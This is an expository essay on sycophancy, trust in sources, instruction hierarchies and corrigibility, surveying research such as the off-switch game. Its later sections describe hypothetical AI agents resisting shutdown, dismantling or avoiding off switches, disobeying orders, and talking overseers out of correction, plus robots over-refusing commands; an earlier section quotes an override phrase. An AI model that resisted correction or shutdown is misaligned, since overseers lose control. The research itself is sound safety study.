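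Even with an accurate reward, a training method can reduce an expert's influence too early. Suppose an expert and a learner drive equally well, except that in one block out of a hundred the learner loses 100 points in an accident the expert would have avoided. The expert then earns one point more per block on average. In Affinita and colleagues' method, the margin the expert must reach to keep its share of control grows with the spread of the results, which rare accidents make large. If the two share control equally and the margin is 0.3 standard deviations, it comes to about 2.1 points. The expert's one-point advantage falls short of this, so its share falls even though it is the safer driver. A separate share for each kind of situation could keep the expert available where it matters, but the program would have to recognise those situations in advance.

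The Q-filter can also discard a demonstration of what a particular person wants. Suppose most diners like nuts, and a kitchen robot's reward counts only those diners' enjoyment. If one customer asks for a cake without nuts, the Q-filter will drop a demonstration of making it, even if the critic is accurate.

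## How language models weigh what people tell them

A trained language model in a conversation has no reward to check people's claims against. When a user says an answer is wrong, the model can rely only on its own knowledge, the objection, and whatever the text reveals about the user. Its training may also have taught it to agree. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier research that traced *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with its user, partly to human raters who preferred answers that agreed with them.

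### Objections without reasons

In many tests of sycophancy, the user objects to an answer without saying why. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), such objections have led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording.

These figures leave out the wrong answers that a model corrects after an objection. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and after every answer, right or wrong, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a model starts with a share *a* of its answers right, then drops a share *k* of those and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

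(1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. It dropped 13.6% of these and corrected 43.2% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started with more than 76% of its answers right would have lost accuracy, because it would have dropped more right answers than it gained by correcting wrong ones.

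Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before settling on its second answer. When Lee cut this limit to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its overall accuracy did not improve. The model had not been allowed to reason before its first answer, so the improvement under the longer limit may come from the chance to reason rather than from the objection. *Not One Belief*, by contrast, found that neither empty challenges nor simply asking again corrected models' wrong answers, and that the challenges made models drop right ones.

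Stopping a model from giving in can also stop it from correcting itself. In a version of the test without reasoning, Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers. The model then never abandoned a right answer, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model abandons a right answer when the user offers nothing new and how often it corrects a wrong one when the user supplies evidence.

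A model can also concede in its wording while keeping its answer. OLMo 2, another model in Lee's study, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but dropped only about 20% of its right answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models in several languages bury their corrections of false claims in affirming phrases, and that this phrasing affects how well the replies correct people's beliefs.

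### Differences between models and generations

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, then received a one-line reply from the user. They replayed every conversation with and without that line and compared how often the model changed its verdict. This table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdicts with the line than without it, in percentage points.

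| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the main panel of ten models, how easily an opinion moved a model was almost unrelated to how easily a question did. A single sycophancy score would therefore hide that Sonnet 5 resists questioning better than Sonnet 4.6 but gives in to opinions much more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a different measure, the balance of points for and against the user's side in a model's first response. Every model tested, including ones in use in September 2026, gave more points for the user's side than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

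The effect of a user's opinion also depends on how sure the model was to begin with. As with any yes-or-no advice, the user changes the answer only if their influence outweighs the model's confidence. On ten stories where Sonnet 5's verdicts had been split, the user's opinion raised its rate of changing sides by 91.7 points. On stories where it had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21, the increase was 17.5 points. The user's opinion didn't move Claude Opus 5 in either case.

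The moral stories had no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Two models responded to pressure in opposite ways. Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pressure, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pressure, and most of those replies ended on the right answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku 4.5 switched to the user's answer in 98% of the replies where it showed no working, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would wrongly class Sonnet 4.6's corrections as giving in to the user.

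### Holding on to a first answer

Models can also be too slow to change their answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already given it, which made them less likely to change it. The researchers could measure this because a model, unlike a person, can answer the same question again with no memory of its first answer.

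The same models gave more weight to advice that contradicted their answers than to advice that agreed, although Bayes' rule would weight both equally. A model can therefore hold firmly to its answer until someone disagrees, then change it too easily.

Huang and Zhang also saw the first half of this pattern. They took answers that a model gave only occasionally, presented them to the model as its own earlier answers, and asked again. Models switched to a different answer about half as often as they would have if answering afresh, and even less often if the earlier answer came with a rationale. Under pressure, the rationale made models little more likely to keep the answer, on average.

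### Claimed experts and majorities

An answer's stated source can influence a language model more than the user's claimed expertise. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) added a note to trivia questions attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". With the note, seven of eight models changed between 45% and 88% of the answers they had previously got right. A user's claim to be an expert had less effect in the models where the two were compared.

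*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) varied only the stated rank of the person endorsing an answer, for example from medical student to board-certified physician. The higher the rank, the more a correct endorsement helped and the more a wrong one hurt. Models that reason before answering were about as susceptible as the others.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, attributed the same yes-or-no answers to the user's friends, to human experts or to other language models. Half the answers, chosen at random, were right. When nine experts supposedly agreed on a wrong answer to a reading question, four models gave that answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the answer was attributed to nine language models. On moral questions the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about the same influence as language models.

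Giving experts more weight is sensible, and nothing indicated that these experts were no better than chance. A model that is 90% sure of its answer (2.20 in log-odds) should adopt the answer of an expert who is right 95% of the time (2.94). But these models had only a sentence claiming that someone had asked the experts, which anyone could have typed. If there is a 50% chance that the claim is true, and the answer is otherwise a coin toss, then the reported answer is right 72.5% of the time. That is only 0.97 in log-odds, so the model should keep its own answer.

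Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether 12 open models would follow a majority by showing them the same wrong answer from seven other participants (*LLMs Trust Their Own*). The models adopted it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned first. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines went along with a wrong majority on about 32% of trials, or about 5.5% when one other participant gave the right answer.

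Dissenters didn't help the models in the same way. Soffer and colleagues assigned the model and the other participants to groups, some with meaningless labels such as "Blue" and "Green". When answering without reasoning, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time. Adding a correct dissenter from the other group raised this to 21.4%. Even meaningless labels could also make models more independent. A model assigned to Blue followed a wrong Green majority only 4.2% of the time.

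*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models also conformed to a majority, mostly when its answer was close to their own. Ten participants often had no more influence than five. The paper suggests that a few agents could therefore lead a model far from its original answer in small, plausible steps.

### Allowing for a speaker's motives

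In Sperber and colleagues' account of epistemic vigilance, people assess a speaker's honesty as well as their competence. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models also take a speaker's motives into account.

In the first experiment, two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. The first player had easier images. The second player then either received the first player's advice or secretly saw the first player's answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the second role, shifted their estimates further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. They also shifted further when the players shared rewards than when the players competed. But when the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's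 number, while people had moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers.

The second experiment used a rational model of how much a recommendation should count. The model assumes that a speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward and their own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (selfless). Suppose a speaker would earn $100 by recommending an investment that would lose the listener $40. If λ is 0.8, the joint reward is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 100 = −$12, so the speaker would do better to stay silent. A recommendation from such a speaker is therefore evidence that the investment is good. If λ is 0.2, the joint reward is $72, so the speaker would recommend even this bad investment, and the listener learns little from the recommendation.

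Wu and colleagues gave language models descriptions of recommendations about money, property and medicine from sixteen speakers, who ranged from strangers to lovers and stood to gain between nothing and $1,000. Each language model rated how trustworthy the speaker was, how strong the incentive was, and how good the recommended option seemed. The researchers put the trust and incentive ratings into the rational model and checked how well its predictions matched the language model's ratings of the option.

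| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

A model could score well in the first column by consistently trusting the wrong people, but the close match between the best models and human judgements makes this unlikely. The two reasoning models in the table, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than the leading models without built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely around its average, with a correlation of 0.793 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received it.

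This ability almost disappeared with realistic text. Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 paid promotions from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and had three language models rate the channel's trustworthiness, its incentive and the product's quality. No correlation with the rational model exceeded 0.19. Telling the language models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was still only 0.312. Even with this reminder, correlations were generally higher for the shortest transcripts than for the longest, which suggests that the language models give less weight to the speaker's motives when there are more other details.

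The drop may exaggerate the failure. Every speaker was a paid promoter, so their motives probably differed less than those of a lover with nothing to gain and a stranger earning $1,000. The language models may also have judged products by details that the rational model leaves out, such as how knowledgeable the presenter seemed. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, a language model that accounts for motives when they are described simply may not do so in a sales pitch.

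### Human and AI sources

*AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito and colleagues, tested whether language models favour text written by language models. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

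Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to see whether the models favoured their own writing. They chose it only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. The models therefore seem to share a preference for a certain kind of prose. The pattern may be different in hiring. The Smith School of Business (2026) reports that Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models screening applicants may favour résumés written by the same model.

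These results don't show that models distrust people, because the texts differed in style as well as authorship. Separating the two requires keeping the text the same and changing only the label, as *The human-authorship halo* (2025) did with literary passages. People chose the AI version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when it was labelled as human. The AI models in the study also favoured whichever version had the human label. In Nahar, Tripto and colleagues' *Label Over Logic?* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged flawed arguments fairly consistently regardless of label, while people were more easily taken in by those labelled as human.

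Labels had more effect when models saw other participants' answers. In Soffer and colleagues' tests without reasoning, models followed a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when its members were labeled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labeled as human. The rate for humans wasn't significantly different from the 13.3% for unlabeled participants, so the models seem to have given AI sources extra trust rather than discounted people. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, a human expert and a language model gave opposite answers. When the tested model changed its answer in response, it sided with the expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the kind of question. When a friend replaced the expert, it sided with the other language model more often than not.

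Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that the trust models state may not match the choices they make. In mid-2024, eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms across 27 tasks. The researchers then showed them ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had them bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. In these bets, the models tended to choose the algorithm, even when the human had the better record.

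The researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The regression results imply the following chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task.

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
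| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The bias against good human predictors was weaker in larger and newer models, and was no longer statistically significant in the newer ones. Stated trust, however, shifted towards algorithms. The newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than not, and in both rounds the larger models favoured algorithms more than the smaller ones did.

None of these experiments shows that models unduly discount human guidance as they become more capable. Bo and colleagues' bets come closest to testing this, and in them the more capable models made better use of human experts. Opus 5 did not change its judgments of moral stories, even those it was unsure about. That might be a sign of discounting, but it is one model, and a stranger's bare opinion is weak evidence on such questions. A better model should give the same adviser less weight, so a direct test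 would compare models of different ability and check whether each gives people less weight than their accuracy warrants.

### Who may give orders

Developers also train models to rank the sources of their instructions. A chatbot's input usually combines a *system prompt* from the developer, messages from the user, and text retrieved by tools, such as web pages. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues (2024) with formalising an *instruction hierarchy*, which determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual order as system prompt, user, then tools. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and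 data from tools. The model should follow both instructions if they are compatible, and otherwise the one from the higher level.

Models learn which instructions take priority by training on artificial conflicts. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflict with the system prompt, and rewards the model being trained for working out which should prevail. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains a model to treat lower-ranked text as material to work on. If the system prompt asks for a French translation and the user writes "ignore that and write a poem", the correct output is that sentence translated into French.

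This ranking determines whose instructions an assistant follows, but not whose factual claims it believes. Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a Sunday visit to a museum they believe is open every day, but the museum's website lists it as closed on Sundays. The user outranks the website, but the website is more likely to be right about the opening hours. The assistant should believe the website, tell the user, and let them choose another day. If the same page contained an instruction to buy the most expensive tickets, the assistant should ignore that instruction, even if the opening hours were accurate.

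A model can make mistakes by confusing a source's authority with its reliability. If it treats the user's rank as evidence, it will accept the user's mistake about Sundays, which is sycophancy. It may also obey a well-informed web page or overrule a badly informed user if it treats reliability as authority. The user usually has both the authority and the best information on what they want, such as a cake without nuts.

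An instruction hierarchy also gives little protection against false information. The note about a "verified source" in *Authority Bias in Language Models* contained no instructions, so a model could rank its instructions perfectly and still accept the note as true. Adding a high-ranking instruction about how to weigh objections may not fix the problem either. Lee added a system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. With short replies, the share of correct answers the model abandoned went from 7.9% to 7.3%, which was not a measurable improvement.

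## When an agent should override human instructions and corrections

Developers who rank the sources of a model's instructions must still decide what the model should do when the highest-ranking person seems to be making a mistake. The hardest case is an order to stop. If an agent stops only when it agrees with the order, people can't rely on the order to stop an agent whose judgement has gone wrong. But if the agent always stops, a careless person can halt it just as it is about to prevent an accident.

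### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows whether U is positive or negative, but the robot has only an estimate of U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, so both get the same payoff.

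| Robot's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human presses the switch only when U is negative. Waiting then yields U if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, so the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does better on average if it thinks both are possible. This holds even for a robot that is 99% sure the action is good, because the human's decision gives it useful information. A power cut would give it no such information, so the robot would have good reason to guard against one.

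The result changes when the human can make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

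Waiting is therefore better than acting only while *e* is below 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence (p) | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

As with yes-or-no advice, the human should decide only if they are right more often than the robot. A human who errs 10% of the time is a valuable check on a robot that is 70% sure but hinders one that is 95% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about U has no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake.

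Higher stakes can slow this loss of deference. If the bad outcome costs 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% sure should still wait for a human who errs up to 34% of the time. People may also be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β at 5, the human makes the wrong decision 12% of the time when the action is worth plus or minus 10, and 45% of the time when it is worth plus or minus 1.

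For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula:

gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is the value of the human's information, and the second is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the first term. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

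A designer might make the robot permanently unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait. But the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Learning when to disobey

The off-switch game involves a single decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can use them to work out what the person wants.

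A person who prefers tea orders it nine mornings out of ten, but on the tenth, half asleep, asks for coffee. An obedient robot serves the wrong drink that morning, while a robot that infers the person's preference from all the orders serves tea every day. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model of the person and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule does at least as well for the person, on average, as one that obeys every order. The two do equally well only if the person never gives a wrong order.

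A robot must sometimes disobey to get more reward than it would by always obeying. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robot followed most orders at first because it had little other information. Its obedience then fell until it followed only the orders that were right. In the long run, the robot could gain more by disobeying when the person was more erratic, but it took longer to learn from that person's orders.

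The proof assumes that preferences stay fixed. If the person has stopped liking tea, the tenth morning's order is the first sign of the change, and a robot that has already concluded that the person prefers tea will treat the order as a mistake.

A wrong model of what people can want has a similar effect. Suppose a heating system assumes that its owner wants the house either as warm as possible or as cool as possible, and can choose between 18, 20 and 22 degrees. No preference that the system can represent makes 20 the best setting, so it never follows an order to choose 20. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still ended up doing better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and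 colleagues therefore advise designers to include too much in the model rather than too little.

Mistakes about how often the person errs matter less for some robots. One type infers whichever preferences make the person's orders so far most probable. If it assumes the person is twice as erratic as they are, it infers preferences that are twice as strong but ranks the actions in the same order, so its behaviour doesn't change. A fully Bayesian robot also uses starting beliefs about what people want. If it greatly overestimates how erratic the person is, it gives their orders too little weight and may keep relying on those starting beliefs. The Bayesian robot would do better if every assumption were correct, but the simpler robot is safer when the assumption about the person's errors is wrong.

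Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model would have led it to the same action given that order alone. A sound model should pass almost every time. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test protected robots with missing features and did not reduce the long-run performance of the others.

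The test can't catch every fault. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the person choose this action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then takes the bad action forever. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would pass the test and never shut down. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

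### Mistakes worth preventing

The case for disobedience is clearest when a person's mistake would hurt someone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't know what the switch is for. Adults can also give dangerous orders. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) mentions a household robot asked to carry boiling oil near children.

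Their benchmark, EED Gym, tests whether a simulated robot can refuse such orders without refusing too many others. The robot receives a series of commands, some risky, along with a noisy estimate of each command's risk and signs of how the person is feeling. It can comply, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification, or suggest something safer. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands, compared with 25.8% for one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold.

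Four versions of a robot trained by reinforcement learning kept the figure below 2% with the kinds of people they had trained with. The figure rose to between 8% and 11% with unfamiliar kinds of people and altered conditions, such as noisier risk estimates. The robots also became more cautious, refusing about 26 to 31 times per episode, up from 14 to 17.

Giving the robot options between obeying and refusing helped a good deal. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the options to ask for clarification or suggest an alternative, their standard robot's harm rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. Its score for refusing at the right times, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary refusals, fell from 0.81 to 0.46 out of 1.

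They also asked 54 people to rate robots in ten written scenarios, such as a supervisor telling a robot to lift a crate above its rated capacity. On a seven-point trust scale, robots that complied averaged 2.8, while robots that refused and explained their concern or offered another solution averaged more than 6. But every request was clearly risky, so the survey doesn't show how people would react to a robot that refused a reasonable request.

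In EED Gym, the designers decide what counts as harm, and the robot receives an estimate of the risk with each command. A real robot would have to judge the danger on its own. Refusing to lift a crate is less drastic than refusing to stop, because the supervisor can still switch off a robot that wrongly refuses to lift.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. The essay *updated deference*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, is about what happens once the robot can get that knowledge another way. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the argument, known as the problem of fully updated deference.

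Suppose a powerful robot thinks that the people of a town want a garden, a playground or a car park on a piece of land. It starts on the garden, and people run for the off switch. The robot concludes that they want one of the other two, and considers these equally likely. Building the right one is worth 10 and building the wrong one is worth 0, so picking one at random is worth 5 on average. If the robot lets people switch it off, they will build what they want themselves, less skilfully. That result is worth 7, so at this point the robot should let them switch it off.

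But the robot could also keep people away from the switch, find out which of the two they want, and then build it. If that is worth 9 after subtracting whatever is lost in finding out, the robot should resist. It doesn't need to know yet which one they want, because expecting to learn this from them already gives it a reason to disobey.

If the town did want a playground, the robot's resistance would at least produce a good one. Resisting is dangerous because the people may have wanted to leave the land alone. The robot doesn't consider that possibility, so nothing it observes will convince it that they did, and it still calculates that resisting is worth 9.

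*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and who expect to be able to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure how to satisfy people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. It learns from people throughout, but resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging them, because it is certain that it should maximise their internal satisfaction.

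In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. They acknowledge that this leaves a gap, because a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

One proposed remedy is to give the agent doubts that no evidence could settle. According to *updated deference*, this fails because the agent would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue whatever did best on average, as if it were certain. If it could learn nothing about the right goal from people's behaviour, it would also have no reason to think people would pursue that goal better than it would. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a related limit on robots that infer goals from actions. When an action is best under two different goals, a robot that sees even a perfectly rational person take it may remain unsure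 which goal they have. The paper treats this ambiguity as a source of incorrigibility rather than a safeguard.

Stuart Russell, who worked on the off-switch game, replies to Yudkowsky in an exchange that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He objects that Yudkowsky's argument gives the agent absurdly narrow beliefs. He says an agent should start by considering a very wide range of things people might want and rule them out only gradually. While it still has doubts, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even waiting and observing can do harm, for example if the agent is blocking a railway line, so it would have reason to let people stop it then too.

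Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. It can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. Russell also argues that a small error needn't matter. If the agent's final idea of what people want gives them at least 99.9% of what they could have had, they will probably still be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky thinks that any rule for learning human values that people can now write down would fall much further short. He adds that even an agent that learned them perfectly would be safe because it was right, and would still not let anyone correct it.

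Astral Codex Ten suggests that the disagreement depends on whether an agent's model of what people want could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. Milli and colleagues' simulations give some support to Yudkowsky on this, since their robots did badly when the model left out something that mattered, and some to Russell's remedy, since robots with overly broad models did well. Neither result shows how hard it would be to build a model broad enough to include everything people care about.

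A second reply is that people's wishes change, so there will always be more to learn from them. Suppose a robot is 95% sure what someone wants today, and there is a 5% chance each month that they change their mind. If the robot doesn't check for a year, its confidence falls to about 51%, and in the earlier example it should defer to someone who errs up to 49% of the time. People also know things about their own circumstances that a robot may not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what someone valued could lack a crucial fact and choose an action the person knows would be disastrous.

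This reply works best for requests such as one for a cake without nuts. It protects people less when an agent can predict their wishes well, or when they want something but not its consequences. It also gives the agent a reason to keep asking people questions, which is different from a reason to let them switch it off.

### When the agent's confidence is the fault

All these calculations use the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. In the earlier example, where the action is worth plus or minus 10 and the human errs 10% of the time, a robot that is 95% sure acts without waiting. If it is really right only 70% of the time, it earns 4 on average instead of the 6 it would have earned by waiting. If its confidence is justified, waiting would reduce its average by only half a point. Always waiting is therefore better if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the robot is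 this overconfident.

A careful agent could account for that chance, but the fault may lie in the part of the agent that does the calculating. Carey shows this with another game. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has and advises the robot. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the −50 outcome at +54. Such a robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because it values both outcomes above 1. As a result, 5% of games end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since no game can earn more than 2, the average is negative however good the human's advice is.

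An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees shutting down as a loss. It helps if the robot has to shut down when told to, because the human can then always ask for the safe action and stop any robot that ignores the request. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

The best argument for a fixed commitment to accept correction is that people need an off switch most when the agent's beliefs or goals are wrong, which is also when the agent is least likely to conclude that it should obey. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple piece of code that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

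A capable agent may still find ways around a switch it can't disobey. In another version of Carey's game, the faulty robot avoids the places where the switch works. Soares and colleagues study whether designers could remove this incentive by rewarding the agent for shutting down. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 to the agent, shutting down is worth 20, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. The agent expects 60, so it would give up as much as 40 to make sure nobody presses it. If shutting down is worth 180 instead, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, so it might behave alarmingly on purpose.

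Setting both values to 100 makes the agent indifferent, but Carey shows that it will dismantle the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, such as parts it can use for something else. Soares and colleagues also want an agent to make sure that any agents it builds obey shutdown commands, and not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists correction in ways like these. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

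### Authority that does not depend on being right

A taxi passenger can end the ride early even if the driver knows a better place to stop, and a patient can refuse an operation that the surgeon is right to recommend. These decisions stand because the passenger and the patient are entitled to make them. If an agent treated human correction the same way, it would comply regardless of how often the human was wrong or how skilled the agent became.

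To illustrate when disobedience is justified, Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The reason could be that owners usually know more about driving than children do, or that the car belongs to the owner. These explanations lead to different behavior only when the owner makes a mistake. If expertise matters, the car should overrule a tired owner once it is confident enough, but if authority matters, it should warn the owner and then give up control. The child's case doesn't favor either explanation, because the child has neither expertise nor authority.

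A commitment to human authority can also address the problem of fully updated deference, because it still applies after the agent has finished learning. But it changes the agent's goal. An agent whose only goal is to satisfy people's preferences might still not defer, and designers would have to find a way to make the commitment last.

An agent can obey every order and still avoid being shut down by talking its overseer out of pressing the switch. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) therefore describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Nayebi (2026) argues that this kind of goal is more neutral than trying to specify all of human value, since it requires only that people can correct the system if it goes wrong.

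A person's authority over an agent also has limits. A car's owner can tell it to stop, but not to drive into a crowd. One way to respect both the authority and its limits is to let an agent refuse to do something harmful but require it to stop when told. Stopping is usually safer than acting, but a car that stops on a level crossing endangers everyone in it. Soares and colleagues regard defining safe shutdown as a hard problem in itself. An agent required to stop could still object, explain the danger and suggest a better moment, as long as the person has the final say.

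### What developers said in late 2026

Human control is the central theme of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which appeared in draft on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and will guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for those models in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the draft bans certain actions and that the company was asking for feedback on it.

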